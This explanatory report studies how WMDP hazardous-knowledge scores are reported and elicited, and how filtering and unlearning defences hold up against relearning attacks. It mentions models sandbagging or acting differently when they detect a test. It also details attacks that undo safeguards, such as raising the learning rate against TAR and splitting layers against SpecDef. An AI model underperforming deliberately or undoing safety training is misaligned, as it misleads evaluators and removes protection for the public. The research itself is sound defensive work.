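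At scores this high, the missing details matter little. If a model gets 90% right, refusals and deliberate errors can have lowered its score by at most ten points. If a model scored 30%, the same gaps in reporting would leave a reader unable to tell ignorance from refusal or sandbagging. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, acknowledges that a model may behave differently if it recognizes a test. In audits of its behaviour, Grok 4.20 mentioned 9% of the time that it might be under evaluation.

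### The same score, two conclusions

xAI's conclusions changed more than the scores did. On the Grok 4 card, the company called the model's biology capabilities expert-level and said it had added filters against biological and chemical weapons requests because of them. It also noted that a high score indicates greater capability to enable weapons development, "not necessarily increased risk". The cards for Grok 4.1 and Grok 4.20 compare the scores with human baselines of 61% in biology and 43% in chemistry. xAI warned that these probably underestimate specialists in the exact field of a question, but it again responded to the results with filters.

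Three months later, Grok 4.5 scored almost exactly the same as Grok 4.20 in biology. xAI no longer listed the human baselines beside the WMDP scores. This time it described the model's dual-use knowledge as "solid but sub-threshold" and inferred that the model would give limited practical help to someone already trained. xAI repeated this conclusion for Grok 4.6, which it placed below the safety thresholds in its framework.

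Neither card gives a threshold for WMDP. The December 2025 version of the framework lists WMDP among the benchmarks that xAI uses, but doesn't set a threshold for it either. The framework's only numerical criterion for biology and chemistry is that a model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, from a separate set that xAI developed with the biosecurity organization SecureBio. This criterion concerns refusals, so a model that knew every WMDP answer could meet it by declining to help. The framework mentions plans for further thresholds, so xAI may have adopted one for WMDP internally, but readers of the cards can't check the claim that a score of 90% falls below it.

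The inference about trained users may still be right, since an experienced virologist presumably gains little from a model that can answer multiple-choice questions about virology. But Li and colleagues were also concerned about people without that training, and a high score gives no reassurance about them.

### Versions without refusal training

Some developers avoid refusals by testing a helpful-only model, a version trained to follow instructions but not to refuse. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, compared eight developers' elicitation practices in *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). Elicitation is an evaluator's effort to bring out a model's full capabilities.

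| Developer and model | Helpful-only versions | Other elicitation reported |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Yes, for biological, chemical and similar weapons | More computing time, tools, prompts revised after failures |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Yes, but not stated for which tests | Repeated attempts, tools |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | None listed | Repeated attempts, tools, revised prompts |
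| Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud | None listed | None listed |

The comparison dates from November 2025, and the models it covers have since had successors. Its entry for xAI also depends on the definition of elicitation. According to the Grok 4 card, xAI removed safeguards for these tests, but the Future of Life Institute credits the company with no elicitation. The institute uses the term to mean working to improve a model's answers, which goes beyond removing a filter so that the model will answer.

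The deployed model, tested with its filters off, has the weights that customers use, but refusal training may still lower its score. A helpful-only version has no refusal training, although its knowledge could differ slightly because the developer trained it differently. A low score is more informative when it comes from the helpful-only version. Łucki and colleagues undid refusal training on WMDP biology with little fine-tuning, so the helpful-only version's score is closer to what someone with the weights could obtain.

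Testing a helpful-only version of a model rules out refusal as the cause of a low score, but not other causes. If the developer has also applied unlearning, it may still suppress the knowledge, and a model that had learned to underperform deliberately might continue to.

### The European Union's standard for elicitation

The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) is an official European Union standard for this kind of testing. It applies to the small number of developers with the most advanced models. Signing the code is voluntary, but developers that adhere to it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act (European Commission, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*).

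Appendix 3.2 of that chapter covers elicitation. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, signatories must use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art. These methods must minimize the risk that the evaluator fails to bring out what the model can do and the risk that the model deceives the evaluator. They must also match the capabilities of people who might misuse the model and the uses the developer expects. Examples include fine-tuning, better prompts, tools and more computing time.

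Deliberate underperformance falls under the requirement on deception. Refusals fall under the first requirement, because a test that counts a refusal as ignorance has failed to bring out what the model knows. The requirement to match potential attackers makes the standard stricter for open-weight models, which attackers can fine-tune. The summary doesn't name a benchmark, set a maximum score or require developers to build a helpful-only version, so they have some freedom in how they meet the standard.

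Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed the whole code, while xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba are not on the Commission's list of signatories. The AI Act's rules for these models took effect on 2 August 2025. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement, and the Grok 4.6 card is dated ten days later.

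## Low scores built to last: filtered training data and tamper-resistant unlearning

A developer who publishes a model's weights needs its WMDP score to stay low even after hostile fine-tuning. One approach is data filtering, which leaves hazardous documents out of the training data so the model never learns from them. Another is unlearning that resists retraining. Filtered models are also useful for comparison, because researchers can use them to measure how a model without most of the hazardous knowledge scores on WMDP and how fast it can learn that knowledge.

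### The Deep Ignorance models

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) tested filtering in *Deep Ignorance* by training several language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The models had the same design but different training text. They trained each model on 500 billion tokens of web pages, then on 50 billion tokens with a larger share of scientific and encyclopedic text. The training runs cost up to $476,000 in computing, which helps explain why researchers rarely have a model that never learned the hazardous material.

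The filter began with a blocklist of 6,178 scientific terms that Llama 3.3 70B picked out of the WMDP biology papers. About 8.4% of the web pages contained two or more of these terms. The "strong" filter removed every such document. The "weak" filter did the same for the first 500 billion tokens. For the last 50 billion, it passed these documents to a classifier, a small language model trained to recognize text like the WMDP papers. The classifier removed a document if it estimated the probability of a match at above about 1%. This cut the share of documents removed in that phase from 9.4% to 5.0%.

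Both filters discarded a lot of harmless text. On a test set that included web pages, the blocklist caught 98% of the relevant documents, but 56% of the documents it flagged were false alarms. O'Brien and colleagues accepted this because they wanted to miss as few relevant documents as possible. They replaced the removed documents with other text so that every model trained on the same number of tokens. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation.

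### Questions a model can answer without the knowledge

O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option gets 46% of the WMDP biology questions right. In one question, about an enzyme that influenza viruses use to copy themselves, the right option is the longest and most specific. The researchers also gave three large models the four options without the question, and the models scored 54.7%, 51.4% and 50.1%. One of these models, Llama 3.3, has a knowledge cutoff before WMDP's release, so it is unlikely to have memorized the answers.

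The researchers therefore built two stricter tests. The first leaves out the 405 questions that all three models had answered correctly without seeing the question, and keeps the other 868, which the researchers called "robust". Three independent guessers would all be right on only about 20 questions. The second is a cloze test, which scores the text of each answer instead of its letter and never shows the model the options together. It has 1,076 questions, because 197 make no sense without the list of options.

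| Test | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,273 biology questions | 52.8% | 39.9% | 41.2% |
| The 405 dropped questions | 73.3% | 49.1% | 56.8% |
| The 868 robust questions | 43.2% | 34.7% | 33.9% |
| Cloze test | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| MMLU | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| Average of MMLU and three other general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

On the cloze test, both filtered models score within the range expected from guessing. On the full set, the strongly filtered model still scores about 40%, and much of the difference probably comes from clues in the options. Even the robust questions contain some clues. Llama 3.3 got 696 of the 1,273 questions right from the options alone. Dropping 405 of those left 291 correct answers on the 868 robust questions, or 33.5%. The filtered models scored about the same on the robust questions when given both the questions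 and the options.

The low scores don't seem to come from unfamiliarity with the multiple-choice format. When O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered and weakly filtered models on nearly 99,000 extra multiple-choice examples, screened for biology, both gained about two points on the robust questions.

These results cast doubt on 25% as the target for unlearning. A model that had read almost none of the relevant documents scored about 40% on the full set. The RMU version of Zephyr-7B scored only about 30%, even though the original Zephyr-7B was stronger than the filtered model. RMU must have disrupted the model's ability to pick out a plausible option as well as its use of virology. The 40% is only a rough estimate of how a model without the knowledge would score, since a different model would use the clues differently and the filtered models may have learned some relevant facts from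 the remaining documents.

### Ten thousand steps of hostile training

O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on 24,453 papers from the WMDP forget set, including the sources of the questions, for 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. They report that the filtered models resisted this training throughout, and that it was more than ten times as much as earlier defences had withstood. Those defences had typically failed within a few hundred steps.

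They mainly compared filtering with circuit breaking, which trains a model so that its activations on hazardous text are at right angles to the original ones. Like RMU, it scrambles the processing of that text. Circuit breaking did somewhat better than filtering on ordinary multiple-choice questions but was much easier to undo. Fine-tuning on Wikitext quickly made circuit breaking ineffective but did not change the filtered models' biology scores.

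The Wikitext result is better evidence of what the models knew, because encyclopedia articles on general subjects could not have taught them the answers. Circuit breaking had suppressed knowledge that was still in the weights, while the filtered models had little to recover. The hostile training used papers that contain the missing information, so it measures how much training a model needs to learn the subject from them.

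The researchers also fine-tuned the weakly filtered model on 80,000 of the documents that the filter had removed. For the same number of tokens, this raised the biology scores less than fine-tuning on the WMDP papers did. The researchers expect that an attacker with everything the filter had removed could do better.

The researchers themselves say that 10,000 training steps is not very much. An attacker who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands more at little extra cost, so the harder part may be finding good text to train on. WMDP itself was expensive to make, and a collection of truly dangerous documents would take more expertise. But nobody has measured how the effort of building such a collection relates to the harm it makes possible.

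O'Brien and colleagues also tried to strengthen filtering by teaching the model falsehoods. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the WMDP papers with errors and added the results to the training data. This gave no clear benefit and often raised the biology score. They suspect that the biology-themed text made the model better at exploiting clues in the questions.

### Limits of filtering

A filtered model can still use information that a user supplies. To measure this, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude write 1,000 questions that non-experts would struggle to answer without reading the abstract of a particular paper. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract. Adding circuit breaking stopped the models from using the abstract, but no combination of defences worked when an attacker both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

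Filtering also works better for facts than for behaviour. When earlier researchers removed toxic text from training data, some of the resulting models were easier to manipulate into harmful replies. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model needs precise facts, found in a small share of documents, to explain virology, but can be rude or compliant without any particular fact. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise concludes that filtering seems more effective for broad domains of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. It lists cost, filtering errors and damage to data quality as obstacles.

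*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) objects to the whole approach, arguing that models refuse hazardous requests more precisely when they know more about the subject. Its method places a special marker before hazardous sentences during further training and teaches the model to refuse. The resulting models scored poorly on the hazardous-knowledge benchmark and kept 93% of the original MMLU score. They are designed to withhold knowledge they still have, so their low score gives little reassurance about releasing their weights openly.

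The Deep Ignorance models were also small and hadn't been trained to follow instructions. Even the unfiltered one got only 53% of the biology questions right. A much larger model might work out more of the missing facts from general biology, and these experiments can't show how much more.

### Filtering by developers, and in other kinds of model

According to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), most leading AI companies do some basic filtering. O'Brien and colleagues found several that had mentioned it publicly, but none had explained precisely what they removed, how much, or how they checked the result. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) is somewhat more specific. Beam's developers removed duplicates, sexual content and sensitive personal data, and plan to add filters for individual harms. That description doesn't help a reader interpret a low WMDP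 score.

Filtering may be less durable in other kinds of model. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) studied models trained on protein sequences instead of ordinary text and found that fine-tuning could reverse filtering using relatively few resources. The researchers withheld the weights, the filtered data and the fine-tuning code, and concluded that developers also need to control access to models and data.

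Removing a whole document because of a few hazardous sentences also removes its harmless text. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* proposes removing individual tokens instead, which spares more of the harmless text.

### Flattening the loss

Filtering has to happen before training, so it can't help a developer whose model has already learned the material. Several research groups have instead tried to make unlearning harder to reverse.

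One idea is to make the loss on hazardous text nearly flat around the unlearned weights. An attacker's fine-tuning follows the slope of that loss downhill. If the attacker takes a small step of length ρ in the steepest direction, then

new loss ≈ old loss − ρ · ‖g‖

where g is the gradient, the list of slopes for all the weights, and ‖g‖ is its length. With ρ = 0.1, a gradient of length 2 lowers the loss by 0.2, but one of length 0.1 lowers it by only 0.01. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), the best-known method of this kind, guides unlearning towards such a flat region.

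Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, combine flatness with uneven curvature. If the loss curves much more sharply in some directions than in others, the sharpest direction limits the attacker's learning rate, which slows progress in the flattest direction. In a simple model where the curvatures differ by a factor of κ, each step removes 1/κ of the remaining error in the flattest direction. Halving that error takes about 69 steps if κ is 100 and about 6,900 if κ is 10,000. The researchers stress that a large κ alone isn't enough, because the loss can still fall quickly where the slope is steep.

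They added their method, BECON, to NPO and applied it to Zephyr-7B, then fine-tuned the result on samples from the WMDP biology forget set. They measured the outcome as

effectiveness = 1 − accuracy on the WMDP biology questions

so a model that guesses has an effectiveness of 0.75. Plain NPO started at 0.74 and fell to 0.37 after training on 60 samples, while NPO with BECON stayed at 0.64. In terms of accuracy, plain NPO rose from 26% to 63%, nearly the original model's 64%, and the BECON version reached only 36%.

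After training on 60 samples, the model unlearned with plain NPO answered about 470 more questions correctly, which is probably more than those samples could have taught it. The smaller gain with BECON is harder to interpret, because BECON may have removed more of the knowledge or only slowed the retraining that would restore it.

Another of their experiments suggests that slowing is at least part of the explanation. They used BECON to protect Llama-2-7B against training on harmful instructions. After 5 passes through the data, 1% of the model's replies were harmful. The rate rose to 27% after 20 passes and to 53% after 100, when it was about the same as for two older defences. The researchers write that BECON slows harmful fine-tuning "rather than preventing it".

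### Acting on less dominant directions

Activations on hazardous text vary a great deal along a few directions and only slightly along the rest. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, found that unlearning mostly changes the few dominant directions, and that fine-tuning often reverses more than 90% of those changes. In their simplified model,

share of the change reversed ≈ 1 − e^(−c·σ²·T)

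where σ² is the variance along a direction, T is the number of fine-tuning steps and c is a constant. If c·σ²·T is 3 for a dominant direction, fine-tuning reverses 95% of the change there. For a direction with a hundredth of the variance, it reverses about 3%.

Their method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), subtracts the dominant directions from the activations before computing the unlearning loss, so training has to act on the remaining directions. They added it to a strong existing combination of methods and compared versions with almost the same accuracy after unlearning. Similar starting accuracy matters because a model that starts lower has more room to rise, which makes increases hard to compare.

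| Questions | Method | Accuracy after unlearning | Accuracy after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Without MCU | 23.2% | 29.6% |
| Biology | With MCU | 22.8% | 25.4% |
| Cybersecurity | Without MCU | 23.6% | 38.9% |
| Cybersecurity | With MCU | 23.9% | 32.6% |

Accuracy here means the average probability the model gives to the right answer. The original Llama-3.1-8B scored 64.0% in biology and 57.6% in cybersecurity. Unlike most studies of this kind, this one used Deeb and Roger's held-out-facts test, so the fine-tuning text should not have contained the answers. A score of 25.4% therefore means the test found almost no remaining knowledge of biology.

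However, the held-out sets had only about 29 biology and 41 cybersecurity questions, a fifth of the 144 and 203 the researchers started with. A four-point difference on 29 questions is weak evidence that one method is better. In another of their comparisons, replacing MCU with SAM gave a lower score after fine-tuning in cybersecurity (28.5% against 31.6%) but a higher one in biology (31.4% against 26.4%).

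Another difficulty is that MCU targets the changes that fine-tuning is slowest to reverse. The researchers' formula implies that a fact could remain in the weights even if a test of limited length fails to recover it. They partly addressed this with a stronger attack that trained the unlearned model to reproduce the original model's activations. Accuracy on the held-out questions still reached only 28.0% in biology and 28.7% in cybersecurity. This makes removal more plausible, though an attack designed specifically to undo MCU might recover more.

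### Copying the unlearned model into a new one

Distillation avoids the problem of knowledge left in the old weights by training a new model, starting from random weights, to imitate the unlearned model's outputs. Facts that the unlearned model holds but never expresses have no obvious way to reach the new model. In the small networks that Kodama and colleagues examined, only distillation removed a rule from the weights.

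*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* reports that a language model distilled in this way can match one trained only on harmless data. The evidence comes from small models. O'Brien and colleagues describe a 2025 proof of concept by Lee and colleagues that tested models of up to 500 million parameters against up to 500 steps of hostile fine-tuning. The method also requires training a new model, which removes much of the saving that makes unlearning attractive. If the unlearned model still assigns slightly higher probabilities to the right answers, the new model could learn to do the same.

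### The attacker chooses the learning rate

Developers can overestimate a defence by testing it against weak attacks. TAR, an early example, simulates fine-tuning attacks during training so that the model learns to withstand them. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their comparison because other researchers had found that it struggled against fine-tuning and damaged the model's fluency and general abilities. The studies they cite include *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi et al., ICLR 2025).

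In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (February 2026), Rosati, Zeng and colleagues tested TAR and other defences at five learning rates. They trained each model until its WMDP biology score passed 60% or training reached about 510 steps. All the unlearned models in the table are versions of Llama-3.1-8B.

| Model | Starting score | Lowest learning rate (0.000001) | Highest learning rate (0.00003) |
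|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 48.2% | Passed 60% in 93 steps | Passed 60% in 10 steps |
| RMU | 25.9% | 55.8% after 510 steps | Passed 60% in 23 steps |
| NPO | 28.2% | 50.6% after 510 steps | Passed 60% in 46 steps |
| NPO with SAM | 27.5% | 45.6% after 510 steps | Passed 60% in 63 steps |
| TAR | 29.0% | 30.7% after 510 steps | Passed 60% in 66 steps |
| Deep Ignorance, strong filter | 40.8% | No result | Passed 60% in 126 steps |

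TAR looks almost unbreakable at the lowest rate, but a fivefold increase defeated it in 126 steps. None of the earlier defences held at every rate. The strongly filtered model lasted longest at the highest rate, and at a third of that rate it reached only 47.6% after 510 steps.

The 10,000 steps that O'Brien and colleagues reported don't necessarily contradict this, because their main tests used a single, lower learning rate (0.00002) and scored the models on the stricter questions. Rosati and colleagues' training also did more than replace what the filter had removed. It took the filtered model to 61.8%, while the unfiltered version scores 52.8% on the full set. It also raised the Llama model that had never undergone unlearning by about 13 points in ten steps. Passing 60% therefore shows that the model could learn what the test required, whatever its starting point.

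Rosati and colleagues also built a defence, SpecDef, and showed how to defeat it. SpecDef makes some weights very large and adds layers that compensate for them. In the simplest case, a model that multiplies its input by 2 could instead multiply it by 20,000 and then by 0.0001. The output is the same, but if fine-tuning changes the second number by 0.001, the overall factor changes by 20. Training at any normal learning rate therefore wrecks the model. SpecDef blocks harmless fine-tuning too, and an attacker who notices the trick can multiply the two numbers together to get the 2 back.

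The researchers proved that a more general attack works on a class of such defences. If the defence relies on a multiplier M, an attacker can split each affected layer into k layers, each needing only the k-th root of M. With M = 1,000,000 and k = 3, the multiplier for each layer falls to 100. In their experiment with these values, adding two layers let the model pass 60% on WMDP biology in 100 steps. The computation the attack needs grows only in proportion to the size of the enlarged model. Rosati and colleagues conclude that slowing down training can prevent accidents and deter attackers with few resources, but can't guarantee security.

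The proof applies most clearly to defences that change how fast a model learns. A model trained on filtered data is protected differently, because the attacker must supply the missing information, and adding layers doesn't do that.

### What the cost of relearning measures

Most of these tests train the model on hazardous material and count the steps, tokens or examples it needs to reach a given score. This count measures how much training relearning takes, which matters to anyone deciding whether to publish a model's weights. It doesn't show whether the knowledge was still in the model beforehand, because the training may have taught it again.

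Filtered models now provide a rough version of the baseline that Deeb and Roger found missing from this measure. At Rosati and colleagues' highest learning rate, the RMU model passed 60% about five times as fast as the filtered model, even though it started 15 points lower. This fits the other evidence that RMU leaves the knowledge in place, but the comparison is crude because the two models were originally trained quite differently.

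In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) made a cleaner comparison by training matching models of up to about a billion parameters. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and removed the fifth of the training text with the most medical content. In one version, they also ran gradient ascent on some of the removed documents once every 50 steps during the original training. They then counted how many tokens of medical papers each model had to be trained on to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model did.

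| Largest model | Tokens needed | Compared with filtering alone |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering whole documents | 0.10 million | 1 |
| Filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million | 1.5 |
| Filtering individual tokens | 0.23 million | 2.2 |
| Filtering with gradient ascent during training | 2.09 million | 20 |

Adding RMU to a filtered model made little difference, while gradient ascent during the original training made recovering the removed knowledge take twenty times the effort. The increase was threefold in the smallest model and grew with model size. General text prediction hardly suffered, but the model did somewhat worse on biology, the subject closest to the removed knowledge among those it was meant to keep.

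The model that took twenty times as long to learn medicine had seen at least as much medical text as the model with filtering alone, but gradient ascent had made it harder to teach. Slow relearning can therefore come from an obstacle to learning as well as from missing knowledge.

The amount of retraining needed was also small in absolute terms. Glarou and Jaggi trained their largest model on about 20 billion tokens, and even the most resistant version caught up after training on about 0.01% as many again. Predicting the text of medical papers is easier than answering expert questions about them, and part of what the models relearned so quickly may have been the papers' style.
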